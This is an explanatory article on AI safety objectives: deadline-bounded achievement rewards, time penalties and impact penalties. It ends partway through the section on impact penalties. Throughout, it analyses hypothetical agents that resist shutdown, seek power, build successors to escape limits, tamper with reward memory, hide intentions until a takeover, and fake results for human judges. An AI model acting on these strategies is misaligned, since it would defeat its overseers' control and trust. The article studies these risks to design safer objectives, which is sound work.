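# Rewarding an AI for past achievements instead of future states

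## How the timing of a reward shapes what an agent tries to control

Rewarding past achievements is a proposal from AI safety research about how to write an agent's objective. Designers tend to state an objective as a condition in the world, such as a clean floor, a running server, or a cup of coffee on the desk. If the agent's score depends on whether that condition still holds a long time from now, the agent has a reason to guard it, and the surest way to do so may be to control its surroundings and the people who could interfere. Under the proposal, designers would reward the agent only for what it has achieved by a fixed date, after which nothing could change its score. How much difference this makes depends on what the agent can gain by taking control and how soon it can gain it.

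### Agents, states and rewards

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue an objective. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual mathematical setting, the Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in a state, which includes everything about the world at that moment that affects what happens next. The state might be the position of the dirt and furniture for a robot vacuum cleaner, or the state of the whole universe for an agent that acts in the wider world. The agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. The agent receives a numerical reward in each state and tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards over an episode, which is a bounded series of steps. The rule it uses to pick actions is called its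 policy.

The running example is a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The reward at each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks. In a ten-step episode, a diamond that reaches the goal area at step 3 and stays there adds eight points in total, while one that is knocked away after step 4 adds only two, so the agent has a reason to guard the area until the episode ends. If the agent instead received a single point when a diamond first arrived, it could ignore that diamond afterward without losing reward.

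"Utility" is a more general word than "reward". Stuart Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* defines the utility of a state as a number for how desirable it is to be in that state, given everything likely to follow. Under a common assumption, this equals the expected sum of future rewards, possibly with later rewards counting for less. In backgammon, every position before the end has a reward of zero and the final one has a reward between −192 and +192, but the utility of a mid-game position depends on all the dice rolls that remain. Writers on AI safety also use "utility" for the whole objective, a function that gives a number to each possible outcome. An outcome can be the state of the world at one moment or the history, the whole sequence of states and actions, which Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* calls a trajectory.

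A future-state utility $U = u(S_N)$ depends on the state at a later step $N$, often long after the agent has acted. An achievement reward is given for things done by a deadline $T$. It has the form $U = R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T$, where each $R_t$ depends only on what has happened up to step $t$. For example, a robot could be rewarded if a full cup is on the desk at step 1,000, which is a future-state utility, or if it delivered coffee by step 10, which is an achievement reward. After step 10, the achievement reward stays the same whatever happens to the cup.

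Arguments about incentives usually assume that an agent maximises the objective as written, which is an idealisation. Thornley, for example, distinguishes the reward function that developers use in training from the preferences the trained agent ends up with, and the two need not match.

### Why most goals give a reason to stay switched on

An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it helps with the objective, not for its own sake. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any objective creates a few of the same instrumental incentives. His best-known example, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), is a robot whose utility function increases with every chess game it wins against a strong opponent. The robot can't win any more games once it is unplugged, so if it maximises expected utility, it will act to prevent that. It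 also has a reason to make copies of itself, or proxy agents that promote the same utility function, in case it is damaged. Extra computing power and money for chess tutors would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire those too, by theft if that is the easiest way, because its utility function doesn't penalise theft.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies "drives" and says that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them, though the argument doesn't require the agent to have urges. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, derive self-preservation from maximising expected utility alone, since a dead agent cannot achieve its objective, whatever that is. Russell gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee, for which death is not bad in itself but would make it hard to fetch the coffee.

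In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) stated the general form of this argument, which he called the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of achieving many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. The part that worries people most is usually called power-seeking, which means gaining resources, access or freedom from interference because they help with many objectives.

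All of these arguments make an assumption about how long the agent's goal lasts. Bostrom begins the case for self-preservation with an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future". The chess robot has no last game, so every further hour of operation is worth something to it. The coffee robot needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, and Russell's argument gives it no reason to survive after that. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents the connection as an entailment: if a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some period, then shutting it down before that period ends means it achieves less of the goal. This follows whatever the agent's psychology. The premise is not true of every goal, though, because a goal that a successor agent could finish just as well does not require the original to keep running.

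A modest goal can't replace a deadline, because it can limit how much an agent makes without limiting how long it keeps working. In a footnote, Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check helps less than the last, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has no better use of its time, it never stops checking or gathering resources to do so. If its score depended only on which paperclips existed at noon, no check in the afternoon could raise it.

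Discounting, or giving less weight to later rewards, does not have the same effect as a deadline either. Bostrom argues that an agent that discounts future resources exponentially would never reach a date after which further expansion is no longer worthwhile, even though the speed of light limits its holdings to polynomial growth. His reason is that the discount shrinks the present value of the resources needed to launch a space probe 100 million years from now by the same factor, up to a constant, as it shrinks the present value of whatever the probe would gain. With a deadline $T$, however, effort before $T$ can reduce the agent's reward, and whatever that effort yields after $T$ is worth exactly zero.

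Philosophers dispute how far the convergence thesis reaches. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, argues that if an agent's basic desires are drawn at random, decision theory predicts certain biases, including towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving its desires, but these are much weaker than guarantees. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but proves that no notion of power can rank all the options an agent might face, so the thesis predicts nothing in many situations. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) goes further and argues that the leading defences, including mathematical theorems about power-seeking, fail to establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, notes that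 Russell hedges by saying machines will preserve themselves given "more or less" any definite objective, and a machine whose objective is to shut down would be an exception.

Most of this dispute is about what to expect from an agent whose goal nobody knows. A designer choosing between two objectives knows both, and can work out how useful control would be to the agent under each.

### A coffee robot with a deadline

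Suppose a robot must bring a cup of coffee to a room by step 10. It can deliver the coffee directly, or it can first take control of the room by locking the door and keeping people away from its off-switch. Taking control uses up some of the ten steps, so it lowers the chance that the coffee arrives on time. But it also makes the cup far more likely to stay in the room after it arrives.

| Plan | Robot delivers coffee by step 10 | Cup still there at step 1,000, given delivery | Full cup there at step 1,000 |
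|---|---|---|---|
| Act plainly | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Take control first | 0.85 | 0.95 | about 0.81 |

The last column is the product of the two before it. A robot with the future-state utility, which gives one point if a full cup stands there at step 1,000, compares 0.18 with 0.81 and takes control. It would still take control even if that cut the chance of delivery to 0.20, since 0.20 × 0.95 is 0.19. This robot would give up most of its chance of delivering any coffee to make a delivered cup more likely to last until step 1,000. Thornley proves a related result about shutdown: under certain conditions, an agent patient enough to be useful will accept losses at earlier steps to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button at later ones, and a more patient agent will accept larger losses.

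If the robot instead gets the achievement reward, one point for having delivered coffee by step 10, it compares delivery chances of 0.90 and 0.85 and acts plainly. The 0.20 and the 0.95 no longer affect its choice. A lock that kept the cup safe for a million steps would add nothing to its reward, so the robot would not give up even a hundredth of its chance of delivery to get one.

But the result depends on the figure of 0.85. Suppose that seven in every hundred plain runs fail because somebody switches the robot off in the corridor, and that the robot can block the switch without losing any time. Control now raises the chance of delivery from 0.90 to 0.97, so the robot with the achievement reward takes control too. The deadline removes only its reasons to control what happens after step 10. It still has reason to control what happens before then, and premature shutdown is one of the first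 things it has reason to prevent.

Bostrom makes a similar observation about space. A superintelligence that cared only about one small region would still have reasons to gather resources elsewhere, because it could use them to build computers and defences for that region. Likewise, an agent whose reward depends only on a short period can use anything that helps it within that period. The length of the period matters because acquiring power takes effort, and the agent needs time to benefit from it. Ten steps leave little time for this, while ten years leave plenty. Bostrom also notes that agents without an easy way to expand may find expansion not worth the effort, and a near deadline puts an agent in much the same position.

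After step 10, the robot with the achievement reward gets the same score whatever it does, so it has no reason to resist being turned off or to turn itself off.

### The causal-path criterion

The comparison of the two robots follows from a rule that does not depend on the particular numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) states this rule using causal influence diagrams. In these diagrams, a square represents the agent's decision, a diamond its utility, and a circle any other variable. An arrow from $X$ to $Y$ means that $X$ can directly affect $Y$. The arrows never form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

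An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if it could change its expected utility by choosing how its decision $D$ affects $X$ separately from how $D$ affects everything else. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility that results when $X$ takes the value it would have had under an alternative decision $d$, while everything else follows from the decision the agent actually makes. Formally, the incentive exists if, under every optimal policy and given what the agent observes, some $d$ makes $E[U_{X_d}]$ differ from $E[U]$.

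Their theorem reduces this to something one can check by eye. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through $X$ to a utility node:

$$D \to \dots \to X \to \dots \to U$$

The incentive requires a path from $D$ through $X$ to $U$. If no path leads from $D$ to $X$, then $X$ takes the same value under every decision, and swapping in $X_d$ changes nothing. If no path leads from $X$ to $U$, the utility is the same whatever value $X$ takes. Either way, the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, a model can be built in which the incentive is present.

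*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who cares about test results and is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects the results, so the lecturer can have an incentive to control attendance. Illness among the students also affects the results, but the decision does not affect illness, so it creates no incentive to control it. *Agent Incentives* uses the example of a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Its choice of posts affects the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may have a reason to manipulate those opinions. The proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward.

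A deadline removes paths in the same way, but a whole class of them at once. Let $D$ be the choice of a policy at the start, and let $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_N$ be the states that follow. Causes come before their effects, so every arrow between states points forward in time. Under a future-state utility, the diamond depends on $S_N$, and a path from $D$ to it runs through every state in between. Who holds the key to the room at step 500 is on such a path, and so is the condition of the off-switch at step 999. Under an achievement reward, the diamonds depend only on $S_1$ to $S_T$. A path to any of them from a variable at step $T+1$ or later would have to run backwards in time, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on anything later than the last reward. Carey and colleagues note that an agent can never gain by intervening on a variable with no path to its utility, even if it could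 set the variable at will. Complete, effortless control of the room from step 11 onwards would therefore add nothing to the coffee robot's score.

The criterion is much less informative for variables before the deadline. The coffee robot's diagram is the same whether taking control gives 0.85 or 0.97, because changing the number doesn't change the arrows. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues conclude more generally that a diagram can show that an instrumental goal is absent but never that one is present. *Agent Incentives* adds that the method cannot compare the strength of incentives and requires knowing the causal structure beforehand. The theorem covers a single decision, which is enough for choosing a policy in a Markov decision process.

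An agent can also affect things it has no incentive to control. The definition of an incentive excludes side effects, so a variable with no path to utility does not count even if every optimal policy changes it in the same way. The robot that blocks its off-switch to reach 0.97 has no incentive to control the switch after step 10, but the switch will still be disabled at step 1,000 unless the robot or someone else restores it. The same is true of money, computing power or access that an agent gathers early enough to use before its deadline.

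Finally, the argument requires the score to be closed at $T$. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward designers intend from the reward the agent observes, which is whatever number the reward process delivers. Suppose the robot maximises the observed reward, and a clerk reads the delivery log at step 20 and then enters the point. The last diamond in the diagram is then at step 20. The log and the clerk both lie on a path to it, so the robot may have a reason to control them for ten steps longer than its designers had in mind.

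## The 2019 proposal to reward past achievements up to a deadline

In 2019, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested rewarding an agent for past achievements. He was replying to Linda Linsefors, another AI safety researcher, who had proposed an objective that penalizes an agent for every hour it spends on a task. Armstrong thought the penalty would help, but that an agent could avoid most of it by handing the task to a successor, and he suggested the reward to fix this. Their exchange on an online forum contains no theorems or experiments, so the best way to test its claims is to work through examples.

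### Charging the agent for time

Linsefors starts with a bounded utility $U(T)$, which depends on the state of the world at a single time $T$. The designers do not set this $T$. The agent picks it along with the rest of its plan, and maximises

$$U(T) - \lambda T$$

Here $\lambda$ is the penalty per hour, which the designers set, and hours are counted from when the agent starts. Suppose $U$ is 1 if a cauldron is full at $T$ and 0 otherwise, and the penalty is 0.01 per hour. An agent with a 0.95 chance of filling the cauldron in 20 hours expects a score of 0.95 − 0.20, or 0.75. If four more hours would raise the chance to 0.98, the expected score would fall to 0.74, so the agent stops at 20 hours. It keeps working only while the extra time adds more than one percentage point per hour to its chance of success.

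The price also limits how long a run can be worthwhile. An agent that stops at once scores at least $U_{\min}$, and one that runs until $T$ scores at most $U_{\max} - \lambda T$. Running until $T$ can only make sense if

$$U_{\max} - \lambda T \geq U_{\min}, \quad \text{so} \quad T \leq \frac{U_{\max} - U_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

With $U$ between 0 and 1 and a penalty of 0.01 an hour, the limit is 100 hours. Even certain success at hour 101 would score −0.01, which is worse than leaving the cauldron empty.

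Linsefors writes that the agent will never go beyond this limit. That is true if the agent fixes $T$ at the start, but if it can decide each hour whether to continue, the limit holds only on average. Suppose each hour of work has a 2% chance of finishing the job, however long the agent has already worked. Another hour then always adds 0.02 to the expected reward and subtracts 0.01, so the agent continues until it succeeds. This takes 50 hours on average, but about 13% of runs last longer than 100 hours. By hour 100 the agent has lost a full point, which it cannot recover by stopping. Designers who want a firm limit would have to add one separately.

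She lets the agent choose $T$ because designers don't know in advance when more work will stop being useful. Her broader aim is to limit how hard the agent optimises. She argues that with such a limit, designers need to get the objective only almost right instead of exactly right, which she thinks is much easier.

Other researchers had tried penalising an agent's impact on the world. Linsefors argues that this adds no safety if the measure of impact relies on the AI's understanding of human values, because the measure fails whenever that understanding does. If it doesn't rely on that understanding, it has to cover the countless ways the world can change without any guide to which matter, which she considers almost impossible. A deadline instead limits time, which is neutral between values and is a single quantity. She prefers physical time to a count of computing steps because it covers both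 thinking and acting, and keeps passing when the agent delegates.

One commenter asked how designers could set $\lambda$ safely. At 0.5 an hour, the longest worthwhile run is two hours, and the agent may be safe only because it can't do anything useful. At 0.0001 an hour, the longest worthwhile run is 10,000 hours, more than a year. The commenter also pointed out that the agent still searches for the best possible combination of plan and stopping time, so its optimisation isn't mild while it works.

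Linsefors also considered what happens after $T$. She did not want a strong optimiser sitting around with no goal, since some tiny leftover incentive might then drive it until the end of time. Her solution was to add a term for being off:

$$U(T) - \lambda T + P(\text{the AI is off at } T)$$

She knew of no good objective definition of "off", so she used a hypothetical human judgement. The AI counts as off if a person at time 0, shown the state of the world at $T$, would agree that the AI and all its subagents and successors are off. She suggested also asking this person whether the world at $T$ is OK, meaning not significantly worse or in greater danger than at time 0. This adds a term worth up to one point, which raises the limit in the cauldron example from 100 hours to 200.

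The definition works only if the person can recognise a successor. In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, Soares (2017) describes how an agent could exploit a poor definition by meeting the technical conditions for being suspended while a child agent it built fills the cauldron. In a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong says that identifying subagents in general is an unsolved problem and suspects it has no solution.

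### Armstrong's objection

Armstrong thought the time penalty would work well as an extra precaution alongside some other measure of reduced impact. He argued that the penalty alone still leaves the agent with a utility function, and that utility functions give too much incentive to keep control of the future. His general criticism of such methods is that they allow the strategy "create a subagent and turn yourself off". An agent that can build a powerful enough successor could do so in the first hour, set $T = 1$ and switch itself off. The penalty would cover only that hour, and the successor could then work indefinitely.

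He proposed replacing the utility with a reward for past achievements. In his view this precludes the successor strategy and leaves the agent no incentive to continue past $T$, and the definition of the reward could itself include that it stops at $T$. He gave no formula, but a natural way to write the idea while keeping the charge for time is

$$R_1 + R_2 + \dots + R_T - \lambda T$$

where each $R_t$ depends only on what has happened up to hour $t$. The total reward needs an upper bound, as $U$ had, or the limit on the length of a run disappears. Suppose an agent earns one point for every cauldron and fills one every ten hours. It earns 0.1 an hour and pays 0.01, so it never has a reason to stop.

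Whether the objection applies to Linsefors's proposal depends on what $U$ measures. It might measure only whether the job is done at $T$, or it might take into account everything likely to follow, as Russell's definition of a state's utility does. Suppose the agent can either fill the cauldron itself in 20 hours, with a 0.95 chance of success, or spend one hour building a successor that has a 0.99 chance of filling it.

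| Plan | $T$ | Score if $U$ measures prospects | Score if $U$ measures only the state at $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the job | 20 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Build a successor and stop | 1 | 0.98 | −0.01 |
| Build a successor and wait five hours for it to finish | 6 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

If $U$ measures prospects, Armstrong is right, because building a successor and stopping at hour 1 scores 0.99 − 0.01, more than any other plan. But if $U$ measures only the state at $T$, the agent gets no reward for its successor's good prospects, because the cauldron is still empty at hour 1. It still loses 0.01 for the hour, so it would score higher by doing nothing.

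Linsefors wrote that the utility is evaluated from the state of the world at $T$. This favours the narrower reading, under which her proposal already blocks the plan that worried Armstrong. But the evaluation can easily end up counting prospects too. Her own test of whether the world is OK is whether it is in greater danger than before, which depends on what will happen next. And a person judging the state at $T$ may rate a world highly because a capable machine is about to finish the task. Designers using an achievement reward would have to state explicitly that unfinished work earns nothing.

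Neither objective stops an agent from using a successor that finishes in time. In the last row of the table, the agent waits until the cauldron is full and scores 0.93, compared with the 0.75 it would get by doing the job itself. It would still prefer the successor as long as the successor finished before hour 24. The reward therefore rules out only delegation that produces results after $T$.

### A full cauldron at the deadline or a cauldron filled before it

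An achievement reward differs from a $U$ that depends only on the state at $T$ when the agent finishes early. Suppose the designers fix $T$ at hour 20, the agent fills the cauldron by hour 5, and in each later hour there is a 2% chance that someone empties it. The chance that it is still full at hour 20 is about 0.74. An agent rewarded for a full cauldron at hour 20 could gain up to 0.26 by guarding it for 15 hours. An agent with an achievement reward gains nothing by guarding the cauldron, because it already has its point at hour 5.

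An agent that chooses its own $T$ can avoid the wait by setting $T = 5$, so for a single job Linsefors's objective and Armstrong's give almost the same incentives. With several jobs the incentives differ, because all the results have to hold at the same $T$. An agent that must fill a cauldron and then spend ten hours sweeping a hall has a reason to lock the cauldron away while it sweeps. If it received a separate reward when it finished each job, it could leave the cauldron alone.

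Neither objective gives the agent a reason to make its work last past the deadline. A cauldron with a slowly growing crack earns as much reward as a sound one if the water stays in until $T$. Designers could instead reward the agent if the cauldron passes a strength test before the deadline, but the agent would then care about durability only as far as the test measured it.

### What counts as an achievement

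Armstrong did not define "achievement". The word could mean an event that happened, an event the agent caused, or an event for which some process recorded a reward, and each meaning creates different incentives for the agent.

Suppose the agent gets one point if anyone fills the cauldron by hour 20. It then has no reason to stop a neighbour from filling it. But it could also earn the point by threatening the neighbour into filling it, or by building a dozen successors to carry water, because the reward depends only on whether the cauldron gets filled. If the agent earned a point for every filling, it could empty the cauldron and fill it again, so designers would have to reward only the first.

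The designers could instead require that the agent fill the cauldron itself. Threats and successors would then earn nothing, provided the designers could tell the agent's own work from that of a machine it built, a problem Armstrong considers perhaps unsolvable. They would also have to decide who filled a cauldron if two people poured water into it. And because the agent now loses its point if someone else finishes first, it has a reason to keep the neighbour away, or even to tip out a full cauldron so that it can refill it. It also has more reason to resist being shut down before it finishes. Under a reward for the event alone, a colleague could take over and the agent would still get its point, but under this requirement it would get nothing.

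The third possibility is that an achievement is whatever raises the number in a log or in the computer's memory. The causal-path criterion of Everitt and colleagues distinguishes this from rewarding the event itself. The path from the agent's decision to its utility goes through the cauldron, not the log, if utility depends on the event, whereas every path goes through the log if utility depends on the record. Filling the cauldron is then only one way to change the log.

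*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how a capable agent trained with rewards may notice that each of its past successes ended with a high value in a particular memory location. By writing to that location directly, it could get the maximum reward at every step, forever, without satisfying any human request. People would probably shut it down if they found out, so it would have to hide its intentions until it had a workable plan to take over. The paper argues that the possibility of future tampering would therefore give the agent strong incentives for self-preservation and deception. The reward available after a takeover might be so large that, until then, the agent would earn ordinary reward only to avoid suspicion.

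A deadline limits how much the agent can gain by tampering. If the memory can add at most one point an hour and the count closes at hour 20, tampering can yield at most 20 points. The paper's argument depends on the gains from tampering lasting forever, and an agent with a few hours left may expect to gain more from honest work than from a takeover. But if the clock and the rule that closes the count are also in the computer's memory, the agent could alter those too, and the deadline would no longer limit its gains.

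Protecting the agent's objective from change would not solve this. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an agent will not modify its utility function if it takes the effects of self-modification into account and judges the future by its current function. The proof does not cover the percepts, the inputs the function uses to compute a score. An agent could keep its definition of a full cauldron and put a picture of one in front of its camera. The paper describes "hedonistic" agents as the most dangerous kind, because they may turn into agents that care only about surviving. If a deadline held, such an agent would have no reason to survive past it.

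The definition based on the event is the safest of these after $T$, because nobody can later change whether the cauldron was filled by hour 20. But a training process can only respond to some record of events, so designers who want the agent to care about the event itself have to hope that it learns to do so from the record.

### Doubt about the time and about the task

Armstrong's claim that the agent has no incentive to continue past $T$ assumes that it knows when $T$ has passed. Suppose the deadline is hour 20 and the agent's clock reads 21. Clocks can be wrong, so the agent gives a probability $p$ of one in a million to its still being hour 19. Its expected score from an action $a$ is then

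$$p \, V(a) + (1 - p) \, C$$

where $V(a)$ is the expected score from $a$ if there is still time, and $C$ is the score it already has if there isn't. No action can change $C$. The factor $p$ scales the value of every action equally, so the best action is the same whether $p$ is one in a million or 0.99. The agent therefore acts as though it were certainly still hour 19.

This gets worse as evidence builds up that the deadline has passed. A week after $T$, the deadline could still be ahead, as far as the agent can tell, only if every clock is wrong or someone is faking the date, so the agent chooses whatever would work best in those strange circumstances. Linsefors expected such an agent to act "more and more crazy". Her term for being off is meant to prevent this by giving the agent a reason to be off at $T$, before these doubts can arise. If the agent is still running after $T$, however,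 the term gives it no reward for shutting down later. A small penalty for activity at any time would outweigh a one-in-a-million chance that the deadline is still ahead, but then something after $T$ would affect the score, which the deadline was supposed to rule out.

Linsefors also noted that general relativity makes a single physical time $T$ ill-defined, because clocks that move differently disagree. Armstrong did not think this mattered much. Designers could define $T$ in one reference frame, such as the agent's own at the start. A moving agent experiences at most that much time before the deadline, so it can't gain thinking time by traveling. To guard against exotic cases such as wormholes, he suggested using the smaller of the time in that frame and the time on the agent's own clock.

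An agent can also doubt whether it has finished, like Bostrom's agent that never stops checking its 32 paperclips. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom writes that a sensible agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, so it always has something to gain from continuing. Similarly, Soares argues that an agent that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full will use any spare resources to become more certain, perhaps in case there is a leak or "full" means slightly above the brim.

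A charge for time gives the agent a reason to stop checking. Once the agent is 99.9% sure it has succeeded, further work can add at most 0.001 to its expected score, and a charge of 0.01 an hour cancels that gain after six minutes. With a fixed deadline and no charge, an agent that finishes at hour 5 can keep checking and refilling until the deadline at hour 20 without lowering its score. This is a good reason to keep Linsefors's charge even if designers adopt Armstrong's reward.

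But the penalty applies only to time. The agent incurs the same penalty for running a thousand machines for six minutes as for running one, so it has every reason to use all thousand. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* proposes testing whether a goal is limited by checking that there is no sequence of policies in which each takes more effort than the last and the agent rates it higher. The time penalty passes this test if effort means hours, but fails if effort means computers, money or people. For the same reason, an agent with little time may still want a lot of power if it can get it quickly.

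The worry about endless checking is stronger the more literally one takes the idea of maximising. The IEET article reaches no firm view on it and notes how many remote possibilities Bostrom's replies to his critics involve. A remote possibility is enough to keep an exact maximiser checking if it has nothing else to do, but usually not an agent that loses even a little with each further hour. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, suggests that goals that take few resources to fulfil, like short time horizons, should also make infrastructure less attractive than direct work on the task.

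### Haste and human judges

The time penalty gives an agent a reason to hurry, and the fastest way to reach a goal may be harmful. Another commenter on Linsefors's proposal imagined an agent that gets its utility once a widget exists. Ordering the parts through normal channels would take a few weeks. It might be faster to hack into nuclear weapons and hold the world to ransom, so that everyone at the factory worked on the widget without stopping. The agent might also make the widget with self-replicating nanotechnology, and it would have no reason to care whether the nanotechnology was toxic or had an off-switch.

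The form of the objective can change which plan the agent chooses. Suppose ordering the parts takes three weeks, or 504 hours, and has a 0.97 chance of working, while making threats takes 48 hours and has a 0.90 chance. If the objective subtracts 0.001 for each hour, ordering scores about 0.47 and the threats score about 0.85. With a fixed deadline of six weeks and no time penalty, the agent compares 0.97 with 0.90 and orders the parts. With a fixed deadline of one week, ordering can't succeed, so the agent chooses the threats again. A long deadline removes the need to hurry, but it also gives the agent more time to benefit from any power it acquires.

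Linsefors did not claim to have solved this. She wrote that the time penalty mainly stops the AI from Goodharting too hard, which means exploiting the gap between what the objective measures and what its designers want, and does little about side effects that nobody has tried to specify. She therefore recommended adding a term for whether the world is OK. The commenter replied that a world can look fine at $T$ and still contain something dangerous. For example, the AI might have altered physics data so that a later experiment the scientists believed was safe destroyed everything. An achievement reward has the same weakness, since the agent loses no reward if its work causes a disaster after the deadline.

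Armstrong was more hopeful about the human judgements in Linsefors's definitions. Normally, he wrote, the risk is that the AI has an incentive to fool us, but an AI on a time budget might find honesty easier than putting time and effort into deception. Whether it does depends on which is quicker. The agent that can do its job honestly in 20 hours has a 0.95 chance of satisfying the judge, for a score of 0.75. If it could fake the result in 30 hours with a 0.99 chance of success, faking would score only 0.69, so the time penalty would keep it honest. With a fixed 40-hour deadline and no penalty, it would fake the result. If faking instead took 10 hours and had a 0.90 chance of success, the agent would be honest without the penalty, but the penalty would lead it to fake the result, since faking would score 0.80. The time penalty can therefore make things worse when deception is faster than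 honest work, as it is for many jobs.

One advantage of Linsefors's judge is that the person is hypothetical and fixed at time 0. The agent gains nothing by bribing or brainwashing people afterwards, because it can't change what that person would have thought. But it can still arrange the world so that this person would overlook a problem.

Another approach, which Armstrong suggested, is to make the agent indifferent to the human decision ahead of time. *Indifference and compensatory rewards* (Armstrong, 2017) describes how to change an agent's reward and policy without giving it a reason to resist or cause the change. The agent receives a compensatory reward equal to the difference between the two expected values. For example, if approval is worth one point and rejection nothing, the agent would receive one point in compensation for a rejection, so it would gain nothing by fooling the judge.

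An agent indifferent to the judge's verdict would also gain nothing by earning approval, so something else would have to reward good work. Soares describes a similar problem with a suspend button. An agent that expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the button won't tamper with it, but also has no reason to keep it working. It would approve an update that deleted the button's code, or build subagents that ignored the button. Similarly, an agent indifferent to a judge's verdict might build a successor that never asked for one.

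## Building a successor and switching off

Well before his exchange with Linsefors, Armstrong argued in a short 2015 post, *The subagent problem is really hard*, that turning off an AI may achieve very little. Even if designers install an off-button and motivate the AI to let them press it, any agents the AI has already built to carry out its task will keep working after it stops. Armstrong calls these subagents, although they don't have to be weaker than the agent that built them or take orders from it.

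### Limits that cover only the original agent

Suppose designers tell an agent to achieve some result using at most a million computing steps. If the agent can write a program with the same goal and no limit in 200,000 steps, it has obeyed its instructions, and the program can then use any number of steps. Armstrong says the same applies to limits on energy and other restrictions, as long as the agent can build the successor without breaking them. An agent can get around a limit on its lifetime in the same way, and Armstrong later objected to Linsefors's time penalty on that basis.

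Other designs meant to restrain an AI have this weakness too. A satisficer aims only for a good enough result, but it could get one by building a maximiser. An oracle answers questions from inside a sealed computer, but it could stay there while arranging for someone to run an unsealed copy. An agent rewarded for past achievements also has no reason to shut its successor down later, even if it has a motive to shut itself down.

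The argument assumes that the agent can build a successor that shares its goal, which may be difficult. One commenter pointed out that people are very capable and still can't do this, since AI safety is largely an attempt to build agents that want what their makers want. Another suggested preventing an AI from reading its own source code. Armstrong replied that this was possible but would add another point of failure, because the AI might learn about itself by watching how people run it. A world where one AI has been built also contains plenty of tools for building others.

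### Why nobody can simply forbid subagents

Armstrong thinks it is almost impossible to define "subagent" well enough to write a rule against them. He asks whether a corporation is a subagent, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. An employee or a person the AI has seduced might also be one. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be a piece of art or a very slow computer. An infectious idea could turn the whole human population into subagents. A rule broad enough to cover all of these would forbid most ordinary dealings with people, but a narrower rule would leave some of them available to the agent. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of ways to limit an AI's effects, also notes that an agent could persuade a human to do its bidding instead of building anything.

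The best definition Armstrong had found was that subagents are intelligences that plan and react to events. If a meteor were heading for Earth, they would divert it, so an event that should have had a large effect would have a small one. But an AI that knew the definition could program its subagents not to react in the way it described. In 2016 he tried to measure how much information a suspected subagent processes. He imagined an agent that wants a paperclip hidden behind one of a hundred doors, where opening one door seals the rest. The agent will be asleep when someone announces the location, so it sends a simple robot. A robot that picks a door at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that listens to the announcement always succeeds, which suggests a way to measure how much deciding the robot does. But if a guard blocks the doors, an unarmed robot has to talk its way past, while a robot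 with a powerful enough bomb can remove the guard without looking. Armstrong expected the approach to fail without some addition.

Because he could not restrict subagents directly, he turned to limiting an AI's influence. Such a limit should treat everything a successor does as a consequence of the agent's decision to build it, though it doesn't stop the agent from building a successor or make it destroy one. He thought the most promising version was to require that nobody in the future be able to detect that the AI had existed, which would give it a reason to erase every trace of itself, including its successors. He warned that leaving any subagents around would be bad if the definition of influence had loopholes.

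### A penalty that vanishes when the agent is idle

In 2020, Armstrong found such a loophole in a family of impact penalties that other researchers had developed. An agent under one of these penalties maximises $R_0 - \rho$, where $R_0$ is the reward for its task and $\rho$ measures how far the world's actual state is from a baseline state.

The choice of baseline matters. An obvious one is the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) tested it with a simulated agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as an impact. The agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid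 Negative Side Effects* (2021) calls this offsetting. A reward for past achievements doesn't prevent offsetting, because the agent keeps the reward for the rescue even if the vase then breaks.

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids this by looking back only one step. If the agent was in state $s_{t-1}$ and took action $a_{t-1}$, the baseline $s'_t$ is the state that would have followed if it had done nothing at that step. The penalty is

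$$\rho_t = d(s_t, s'_t)$$

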